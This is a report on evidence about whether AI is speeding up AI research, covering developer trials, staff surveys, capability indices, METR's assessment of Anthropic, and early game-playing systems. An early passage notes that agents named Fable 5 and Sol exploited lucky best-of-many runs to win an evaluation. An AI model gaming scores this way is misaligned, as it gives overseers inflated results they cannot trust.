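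The argument works well when tests take few resources and the score measures what people want. In a contest run by Prime Intellect, an AI company, agents worked unattended to train a small language model to a fixed error in as few steps as possible. Most of the winning changes were adjustments to the optimiser, the procedure that updates the model's values. Kirgis and colleagues list this task among those on which agents have beaten human experts. Such results may be less typical than they look, because reports of AI's contributions to research favour successes, as METR (2026) points out in a proposal for measuring this kind of work.

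Small experiments also miss real effects. Suppose an idea has an even chance of being right, and a small test detects a real effect 30% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the idea is right falls only from 50% to 42%. Someone with good judgement would run a bigger test before giving up. The agents in the shadow evaluations treated failures like this as final, so further small tests would have led them to discard more ideas that might have worked.

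Running more tests also produces more methods that win by luck. If a method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 identical runs will be almost two points above its true average. Fable 5 and Sol exploited this effect in InnovationEval. A company can guard against it by rerunning each winner from scratch, but that takes more computing power, and a person or program has to require it.

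More experiments therefore help most when a company has already decided what to measure and how strong the evidence must be. They can make up for an agent's poor sense of which optimiser setting to try next, but they help much less if the agent has chosen the wrong dataset. Full-size training runs are also too expensive to repeat many times.

A good AI reviewer could change this. If models judge finished research better than they produce it, a company could run thousands of projects and keep the few that pass review, or train agents on the reviewer's verdicts. The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations found serious faults, but both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. Researchers would also need to check whether the same reviewers accept strong unpublished papers.

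## Trials and self-reports of how much faster researchers work

The tests described so far measure what an agent achieves alone. At AI companies, agents mostly work alongside people, and an agent that fails half its tasks may still save a researcher time or may waste it. Researchers have timed people working with and without AI, and companies have asked their staff how much it helps. The results range from a 19% slowdown in early 2025 to a twelvefold speed-up in October 2026. AI improved enormously between those dates, but much of the difference comes from how people measured the effect.

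### Randomised trials

METR (2026) has run two trials with open-source developers. In the first, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each task, and the developers recorded how long each one took. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

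The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, since the tools date from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The developers' mistake is still relevant to every survey of this kind, because they were wrong about whether AI had helped at all even though they had just done the work themselves.

The second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and covered more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, making them about 1.2 times as fast. The new developers took 4% less, making them about 1.04 times as fast. Both confidence intervals extend to 9% more time, so neither result rules out zero effect.

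METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty.

A trial can miss a large effect if developers leave out the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours with or without AI, while the tenth takes twenty hours by hand and two with AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a speed-up of 1.9. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the measured speed-up is 1, meaning no gain.

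METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks he had to do without it. Others found it hard to say how long a task took, because they did other things while an agent worked. METR thinks the missing developers and tasks are a minority, which limits the error, but they are probably the ones AI helps most.

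Trials of this kind get harder to run as AI gets more useful, so METR has looked for easier methods. METR (2026) used 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. METR describes the method as a way to find an upper bound. The transcripts cover only tasks that people chose to give to Claude, and nobody did the same tasks without AI for comparison.

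### What Anthropic's staff report

Anthropic has asked its employees about their productivity several times, with a different question, a different group and a newer model each time.

| When | Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | Productivity boost from Claude | 1.5 times |
| February 2026 | Fewer than 20 staff | Productivity gain from Claude Opus 4.6 | Median 2 times, mean 2.5 |
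| March 2026 | 130 people from research teams | Output with Claude Mythos Preview compared with no AI, on projects they would have done anyway | Median about 4 times |
| October 2026 | Staff voting with emoji on Slack | How much faster the best internal model made them at their own work | Average about 12 times |

The March result appears in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The system card, a report that Anthropic published with its Mythos Preview model in April, gives the geometric mean, which is also about 4. A geometric mean gives less weight to a few huge answers than an ordinary average does. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the October figure comes from informal polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

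The table's rise from 1.5 to 12 in little more than a year may not be a reliable growth curve, because the factor by which staff overestimate may well have changed. If that factor had stayed the same, the rise would be real even though each number was too high. The March question was limited to projects people would have worked on anyway, a restriction that the question about speed in October seems to have lacked. Memory is another problem. One Anthropic employee said in 2026 that he hadn't written any code himself for about five months. Someone in that position has to imagine working without AI, whereas the developers in METR's first trial had done it that week and still got the answer wrong.

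Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was somewhat less than fourfold, but finds the overall claim plausible. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is more doubtful. On one straightforward reading in its *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a fourfold gain means that Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if each technical employee could instead do four hours' work in every hour. That is a much stronger claim than that many tasks now take a quarter of the time.

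In a podcast interview in February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated the total speed-up from coding models at 15 to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. The median employee in that month's survey reported a far larger speed-up, a doubling. Both could be right if Amodei meant the company's overall progress and the staff meant their own work.

In its May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR criticised Anthropic's use of staff surveys. In the survey at issue, Anthropic asked 16 respondents whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the job of an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic then relied mainly on their answers to argue that the model could not automate research.

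The lowest probability that staff could choose was "<50%", so someone who thought the chance was 45% gave the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. Anthropic stated in the survey's title and introduction that it would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a risk threshold. Five people first gave answers implying a higher chance, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. It then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never answered the question directly. METR agreed that the model posed very little risk of this kind, but based that conclusion largely on other evidence, including its own tests.

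These flaws would mostly make the model look weaker, whereas people probably overestimate how much it speeds them up when asked. METR's objections to the small sample and to relying on people's impressions apply in both cases.

### Speed and value

METR tried to write better questions in its own survey of 349 technical workers, which ran from February to April 2026 (METR, 2026). It asked separately about speed, meaning how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and value, meaning how much more useful work people produced with AI. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording.

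The same people estimated their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. This rise is much slower than in Anthropic's polls, but it comes from people looking back, and many of them work outside AI companies. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have been more careful because they knew about the 2025 trial, or they may have given it too much weight. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could check public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR recommends that AI companies ask about value and put the question to managers or productivity researchers, who may judge it more accurately than people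 judging their own work.

### From a faster task to a faster project

A made-up project shows why these numbers differ so much. Without AI, it takes a researcher 20 working days: three to plan, eight to write code, five to wait for training runs, and four to analyse the results and write them up.

If AI writes the code four times as fast, the eight days of coding become two, but the researcher spends one more day checking the code. Planning, waiting and analysis take as long as before, so the project takes 3 + 2 + 1 + 5 + 4 = 15 days instead of 20. A fourfold speed-up in coding therefore makes the whole project 1.33 times as fast.

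The researcher also spends a day having an agent build an interactive dashboard for the results, an example METR uses. Building it by hand would have taken ten days. All the work together takes 16 days and would have taken 30 without AI, so the researcher can truthfully report a speed-up of 1.9. But without AI, nobody would have spent ten days on a dashboard. If the dashboard is worth only half a day of ordinary work, the researcher has done 20.5 days' worth of useful work in 16 days, 1.28 times as much as without AI.

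During the five days of waiting, the researcher could start a second project. That would raise the researcher's total output without finishing the first project any sooner, and the second project would need its own experiment compute.

Checking may also take more than one day. In March 2026, METR found that project maintainers would reject about half the code changes by recent agents that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, according to METR's *Notes*. People therefore still have to review changes that pass the tests. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck at the company, which now has Claude review every proposed change as well. It estimates that Claude's review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, so this helps but can't yet replace human review.

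Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees instead build tools to monitor the agents, which is new work.

### What usage figures measure

Companies can count code and agent hours without relying on self-reports. Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged at Anthropic in May 2026, up from a few percent before Claude Code came out in February 2025. But that share could reach 100% with no gain in output if agents wrote the same code engineers would have written, in the same time.

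In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures quantity and not quality.

In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but nobody would otherwise have written them, so Anthropic did not save four years of planned work.

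OpenAI's September 2026 account of its own research organisation covers more kinds of activity. Before June, its agents ran for less time in total than people worked. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using over $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using over $7,000 worth. OpenAI counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

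At Anthropic, Wilmers and colleagues report six hours of interactive agent work for every employee hour by August. This ratio doesn't show how many extra employees the agents are worth, because an agent that spends six hours on a failed approach adds as much to the total as one that spends six hours solving the problem. Wilmers and colleagues also found that the same employees produced more as they adopted new AI tools. That is better evidence of a real gain, though people may adopt a tool just when they have more work that suits it.

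OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but they also had much more compute. Agents have become good at fixing research infrastructure, which probably saves researchers time, and one team stopped holding help sessions because so few people came. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise less than these measures of activity.

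### What eight times as much code implies

Kwa (2026) tried to work out how much more research Anthropic's staff do from the eightfold rise in code. In *Because 8 ≈ e²*, he argues that coding agents alone have plausibly more than doubled a researcher's output. The simplest version of his model assumes that AI helps only with coding. If M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, the increase in their total output, U, is

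U = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is about 2.8. This formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other research work. The true value is unknown, but Kwa shows that it hardly matters in this case:

| Elasticity | Coding speed-up needed for eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Increase in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
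| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

At a low elasticity, extra code is of little use without more of the other work, so researchers spend less time coding. They can then produce eight times as much code only if AI makes coding extremely fast, which leaves them plenty of time for everything else. At a high elasticity, they spend most of the week coding, so a smaller speed-up produces the same amount of code. The two effects almost cancel out. Near an elasticity of 1, the change in U is proportional to

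(ln M)² / 2 − ln M

This is zero when ln M is 2, so M is e², or about 7.4. Anthropic's figure of 8 happens to be close to that.

The result is much more sensitive to the other inputs. If researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding instead of 50%, U falls to about 1.9. The eightfold figure is also open to doubt, because AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, developers added 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa gets an increase of 1.8 to 2.1 times after applying a correction near the middle of that range and allowing for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code.

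Nate Rush, Kwa's colleague at METR, thinks a doubling is plausible but objects to inferring so much from one metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.7 times, and the simple formula gives a speedup of only 1.6. Kwa also assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, but they may write more code partly because coding with AI is fun. But he leaves out help with work other than coding. If AI made that work 1.3 times as fast, his simple estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. His central estimate for coding agents alone is about 2.5.

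With experiment compute held fixed, Greenblatt's formula implies that even a 2.8-fold labour speed-up would make AI progress only about 1.8 times as fast (2.8^0.55). Doubling the pace would take a labour speed-up of about 3.5 times. Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI had not come close to doubling its overall pace, which is compatible with Kwa's estimate for individual researchers.

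## Measurements of whether AI progress has sped up

A company's researchers can work much faster without its models improving any faster. Measuring whether progress itself has sped up requires scoring each new model and checking whether scores are rising faster than before. METR did this for Anthropic in an assessment dated 5 November 2026. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

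That judgement rests partly on evidence that Anthropic kept out of the public version. Outsiders can examine only a trend in a capability index, and the reliability of that trend depends on how well the index measures capability.

### One scale for many benchmarks

No single benchmark can track progress for long, because early models all score near zero on a hard one, and a few years later the best models all score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale, as Epoch AI explains. It uses a method from educational testing. A teacher can compare two pupils who took different exams if enough other pupils took both, because the teacher can use those pupils' scores to tell which exam was harder.

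Each model gets a capability, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which describes how quickly scores on it rise as models improve. The three are related by

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4 but have different slopes. To go from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 35 points on the index for WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 for ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

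A computer then looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 179 models and 38 benchmarks. In its data, the best models' capability rose in roughly a straight line and predicted METR's time horizons fairly well. On the paper's original scale, the best models gained 0.55 units a year, which corresponds to time horizons becoming about 7.6 times as long each year. Doubling that slope would square the yearly multiplier, so time horizons would become about 58 times as long each year.

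Ho and colleagues accept that no single number can fully describe what a model can do. Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did the reverse. If a company concentrates on the skills that most benchmarks test, its models could rise quickly on the index while improving more slowly at other things.

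### Anthropic's own version

METR used AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview distinguishes from Epoch AI's public version. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of that part of the card, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and combines them with Epoch AI's public data. Few scores connect the two sets, so nobody can directly compare an AECI score with a public one.

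The internal version includes models that Anthropic never released, which matters a great deal for measuring a recent change. But outsiders can't check whether its benchmarks favour what the company has been training its models to do. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, which made that model's score less certain. METR's time horizons for the newest models are less certain for the same reason.

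To test for acceleration, Anthropic fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. On METR's graph, the later slope is about 29 points a year and the ratio is 1.9, so the earlier slope must have been about 15 points a year.

### What METR measured

From 12 August to 29 October, METR had access to Anthropic's benchmark scores for unreleased models, forecasts of a future model's performance, measurements from training, compute figures, staffing data and employee surveys (METR's list, quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR also interviewed about 15 employees. It dated each model from the day most staff could use it, since a model can help with research long before its public release. METR did not request or have access to the unreleased models themselves.

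Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data, but METR chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies have given it access to models and free use of them. METR's staff don't seem to have been looking for this result, since according to Mowshowitz they had not expected substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

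In METR's main analysis, AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval reflects only uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how difficulty is spread across tasks, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

The assumption matters because a percentage score has no natural conversion into units of ability. If a benchmark has many tasks of medium difficulty and a few extremely hard ones, going from 90% to 95% may take far more improvement than going from 50% to 55%. The formula assumes a particular ratio between those two improvements. New models score near the top of many benchmarks and older ones scored closer to the middle, so a different ratio changes the later slope more than the earlier one.

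Lorica reports that the ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. Anthropic's pace could still have doubled, because one company can speed up more than the whole field. But the lower ratio makes it harder to attribute Anthropic's speedup to AI help alone, since its competitors also have strong coding agents. Part of Anthropic's rise may be recovery from a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which METR acknowledges could make the later increase look larger than it was.

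### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other AI developers speed up. METR could say that a redaction affected its conclusions but not what had been redacted, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

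The redacted evidence doesn't settle the matter. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that it has a stronger case than the one it could publish. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together. The evidence probably makes some acceleration more credible than the index alone would, but it can't narrow the range much if the people who saw it still thought anything from 1.3 to 3 was possible.

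The whole finding concerns well-specified tasks. It would be compatible with much slower improvement in research judgement, which the index barely tests.

### A steeper line or a single jump

The scores can also be fitted with something other than two straight lines. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redraws METR's graph under several assumptions. One version has a single large jump when Mythos Preview arrived, followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as the old one. If the steeper line begins ten weeks after the jump, to allow time for the new model to affect research, it is 1.69 times as steep.

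A one-time jump in scores and a lasting increase in the rate of progress lead to different predictions. Suppose models used to gain 15 points a year. A one-time jump of seven points is worth about half a year of ordinary progress, after which models go back to gaining 15 points a year. If the rate has nearly doubled, they gain about 29 points in every later year.

A single jump with no other change could explain the results from the public models alone. Mowshowitz considers that reading valid until one includes the unreleased models, which raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9. METR also thought these models made a lasting change more plausible. Even if a jump alone is ruled out, there could still have been a jump combined with a smaller change in slope, and dprkay's versions fit the data quite well.

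A gradual acceleration would fit neither pattern exactly. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which summarises the work by Ho and colleagues, warns that their test assumes a single turning point and that real accelerations may be more continuous. dprkay guesses that Anthropic progressed at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently. There are still too few models after October 2025, and the error bars are too wide, to tell these possibilities apart.

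### What caused the change

METR is confident that faster scaling of training compute did not cause Anthropic's speed-up. In its view, much of the speed-up in late 2025 probably had other causes than AI, but by October 2026 it put AI's share of the acceleration at about 80%, which is a subjective estimate. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

Hiring is one rival explanation. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned it, and one called it the biggest factor. Other staff described changes that clearly came from AI. One told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas.

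The slope alone doesn't show what caused a speedup. *Claude Mythos Preview*, another summary of the system card, reports that Anthropic used the same method on Mythos Preview in April 2026 and got a ratio between 1.86 and 4.3, which Anthropic attributed to human research. Six months later METR found a similar bend and attributed most of it to AI. Both could be right, because METR thinks AI's share grew during the year. But the case for a large AI share depends on evidence other than the graph, and METR's reasons for it are redacted, as Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

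### Anthropic's estimate in August

Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had already estimated, in its August risk report, that AI was making its AI research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic was less confident in this estimate than before, because its most concrete tests had stopped registering improvements.

As Brinsa describes it, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

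The number matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing risks from its models, sets a threshold at two. In Cotra's summary, the company meets it if overall progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI plausibly explains the increase. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its stock market listing filing in early November, Anthropic stated that it might meet the policy's threshold imminently, though Cotra thinks it already has.

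METR's measurement doesn't quite test that. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate in the past, while the baseline for the 1.9 is the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, including the slow stretch. The ratio would be lower against a faster baseline.

The pace of progress can also double over time without AI having doubled it. Suppose Anthropic's pace has gone from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI the pace would be 1.2, so AI makes progress 2/1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast. Anthropic could then truthfully say that AI had not doubled its pace.

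Anthropic's August report did at least address the right question. METR (2026) had objected in May that Anthropic's February report overlooked the chance of a large acceleration before AI could fully replace researchers. A threshold based on speed can detect such an acceleration, unlike a survey about whether Claude could do an entry-level researcher's job.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

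If AI has doubled the overall pace of AI progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra infers this in three steps.

Overall progress here means growth in effective compute. Suppose effective compute used to grow ninefold a year, with chips and software each contributing a factor of three. At twice the pace, it would grow 81-fold (9²). If chips still contributed a factor of three, software would have to contribute a factor of 27, or 3³, which means improving three times as fast as before. If software had instead accounted for two-thirds of the old growth, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's range of 2 to 3 also allows for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it comes from AI.

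Next, if labour and experiment compute count equally and experiment compute stays on its old trend, software progress rises with the square root of labour. Software that improves two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Greenblatt's formula gives labour a slightly larger exponent, 0.55, which lowers the range to between 3.5 and 7.4. In general, the labour speed-up is the software speed-up raised to the power of one over the exponent:

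| Exponent on labour | Software 2 times as fast | Software 2.5 times as fast | Software 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.7 | 9.9 | 15.6 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 9.0 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months the necessary labour speed-up might be about tenfold, but stresses that it could be substantially more or less.

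A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose research effort has to triple every year to keep software progress steady, as the July analysis by Cunningham and colleagues did. Software progress at twice the pace takes twice the effort at the start, and effort then has to grow ninefold a year, or threefold in six months, to keep that pace. After six months the company therefore needs 6 times its original effort, but the old trend supplies only about 1.7 times, which leaves a gap of a factor of about 3.5. If labour alone has to close the gap, the labour speed-up must be 12 with equal weights, or 9.6 with a labour exponent of 0.55.

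The result depends heavily on how long AI has been responsible for the faster pace. After three months, the same calculation gives 6.9 with equal weights, and after a year it gives 36, far above even the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in October. So if this model is roughly right, AI help alone can't have kept software progress at double speed for a year. That fits METR's view that other factors mattered more at the start.

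Cotra notes that the estimate of 10 is close to the staff's figure of 12. I don't think the agreement means much, because the poll was so informal and Cotra's estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. Cotra's 10 also assumes that every activity speeds up, in the strict sense that Redwood Research used, as if researchers had ten days for every day that passed outside. The staff may have meant something weaker.

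The starting figure matters just as much. If the overall pace has risen only 1.4-fold, as it did when METR included other developers, software has to improve 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast as before. With equal weights, that requires a labour speed-up of 2.6 to 3.2 times, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Many estimates of the speed-up for individual researchers are around that range.

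### Whether more research compute did part of the work

Cotra's second step assumes that experiment compute stayed on its old trend. Tadepalli doubts this in a post of 28 November 2026. If AI lets researchers produce ideas and code much faster, each extra chip for testing those ideas becomes more valuable, so a sensible company would buy or reassign more chips for that purpose. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but research compute may still have grown faster.

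In Greenblatt's formula, if AI makes labour K times as productive and each extra unit of compute costs the same as the last, the best response is to raise research compute K-fold too. Software progress then becomes

K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

times as fast. Doubling it takes a labour speed-up of only 2, instead of 3.5 with compute on its old trend. Tadepalli divides the credit in proportion to the exponents. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, gives the result. Of METR's 80%, AI labour keeps 44 percentage points and research compute gets 36, while the remaining 20% stays unexplained.

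Some of METR's interviews also support this. Barlark quotes one researcher who described being limited only by ideas and compute, and no longer by code. METR also expected no serious shortage of compute for experiments over the next twelve months. Tadepalli takes this to mean that Anthropic can just add more.

The weak point is the price of compute. Extra research chips have to be bought in a tight market or diverted from training and serving customers, so each one probably costs more than the last. If the price rises steeply, Anthropic would have added less compute, and AI labour's share would be larger. By Tadepalli's figures, that share would reach 80% only if the marginal cost rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of research compute. If labour and compute are complements, it would stay below 75% even at a fourfold rise.

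Anthropic might also have been slow to reallocate its chips. For the split to be 80% AI labour and 20% research compute, the company must have made less than a third of the adjustment the formula recommends. For example, if AI had made researchers four times as productive, Anthropic would have increased research compute by only about half, when the best choice was to quadruple it. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe of a company that constantly thinks about how to allocate its compute.

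Another way to defend the 80% figure is to give labour a much larger exponent, such as 0.9. Tadepalli responds with Epoch AI's estimates that AI companies spend less on staff than on research compute. If companies spend on each input roughly in proportion to what it contributes, labour's exponent would be below 0.5.

The argument is good, but it shows what a sensible company would have done, not what Anthropic did. Research compute was already growing quickly before October 2025, and only growth beyond that trend can explain an acceleration. Anthropic has not published how much its research compute has grown. Its proposed measurements include a snapshot of how it allocates compute, and it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company. A series of these figures going back to 2024 would largely settle the dispute. Without one, the claim that AI's share is below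 half is about as uncertain as the 80% figure from METR that it starts from.

Which of the two shares to use depends on the question. If Anthropic added the chips only because AI had made them more useful, AI could reasonably get credit for both the labour speed-up and the extra chips, since neither would have happened without it. But if a regulator had frozen the company's research compute, only the labour part would have remained. A labour speed-up of 2 would then make software progress about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.55). This is the relevant number for a software-driven intelligence explosion, which has to keep going without more hardware. It is also why Tadepalli thinks the argument favours rules that restrict research compute.

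Tadepalli's version also fits better with other evidence on researchers' productivity. In the six-month example above, if research compute rises along with labour, the necessary labour speed-up is about 3.5 instead of 10 or 12. Kwa's central estimate for coding agents alone was 2.5, based on data from an earlier period. Reaching 3.5 by October 2026 requires some further improvement, but far less than reaching 10.

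### Discoveries that anyone can count

Almost all of this evidence comes from one company, which chooses what to release. Public records of discoveries avoid that problem. In a METR note dated 14 August 2026, Cunningham and Nate Rush tracked the rate of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised it. METR lists the note among its rougher research updates. An earlier METR note separated human from AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

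Such records have two advantages over a capability index. Nobody can train a model on the answer to a problem that is still open, and finding a new security flaw or a faster algorithm is useful in itself, so there is less doubt about what the records measure.

The pace of AI progress is harder to infer from a count of discoveries, because the count also depends on how many people are looking. If twice as many security researchers run the same model on twice as much software, they may report nearly twice as many flaws. The count also depends on how many discoveries are left to make. When a new tool arrives, people may quickly find all the flaws that were slightly too hard for the old one to find, after which the rate falls again.

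Steady improvement in AI can also look like a sudden acceleration. If a thousand undiscovered flaws would each take an expert 10 to 12 hours to find, a model with a steadily growing time horizon will find few of them while its horizon is two hours, and most of them once its horizon is well past 12. The number of flaws found can then jump within a few months, even though the model has improved at a constant pace. The count can also stay flat while models improve faster, because all the remaining flaws are still too hard to find.

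Of the three fields, algorithms feed back most directly into AI research. A faster way to multiply matrices or train a network can make the next model cheaper, whereas a proof in number theory usually can't. But AI companies have strong reasons to keep their best training methods secret, so an acceleration inside the companies could be absent from the public record or appear there only after a delay.

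## What game-playing systems showed about transfer

However fast AI research moves, its effect on other fields depends partly on whether skill in one field carries over to another. Games provide the longest record on this question. For almost thirty years, researchers have built programs that beat the best human players and then tried to use the same ideas elsewhere.

### Deep Blue

In a rematch in May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5. The machine ran on 32 processors and evaluated 200 million positions a second, according to IBM's *Deep Blue*, a company history. Chess programs of this kind use alpha-beta search, which looks several moves ahead and skips any line of play that is provably worse than one already found. They score the resulting positions by adding up features such as material, pawn structure and king safety, each with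 a weight that people have tuned. IBM also hired grandmasters to advise on the rematch.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) point out in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that programs like Deep Blue could not move to other problems without a lot of human work. For example, a score for king safety is useless in Go, which has no kings. Alpha-beta search transferred better than the chess knowledge. The strongest programs for shogi (Japanese chess) also used it, but their developers had to write new features and many special adjustments.

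IBM claims that Deep Blue had wider benefits, including uses of its architecture in financial modelling and related advances in data mining and drug research. This is plausible for the hardware, since many industries need to check a huge number of possibilities quickly. But IBM gives no measurements, and experience in building parallel computers is very different from skill at chess.

### How self-play works

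AlphaGo, from the AI company DeepMind, relied much more on learning. One of its neural networks had learned to imitate expert moves, and another to predict who would win. AlphaGo beat the European Go champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.

Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games at all. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single network that looks at a board and gives both a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. It starts with random values and improves by repeating these steps:

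1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move, it runs 1,600 simulations of how play might continue.
2. Each simulation follows the moves that look best so far, until it reaches a position it has not examined. The network estimates who is winning there, and the program adds the estimate to the average for every move on that path.
3. The program chooses its real move according to how often the simulations chose each option.
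4. At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner.
5. Training brings the network's move probabilities closer to the search's choices, and its predictions closer to the actual result. The improved network guides the next games.

In step 2, the search picks the move with the highest value of

Q + U, where U ∝ P / (1 + N)

Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability the network gave it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The search tries a move with a high P early, but keeps choosing it only if it produces good results.

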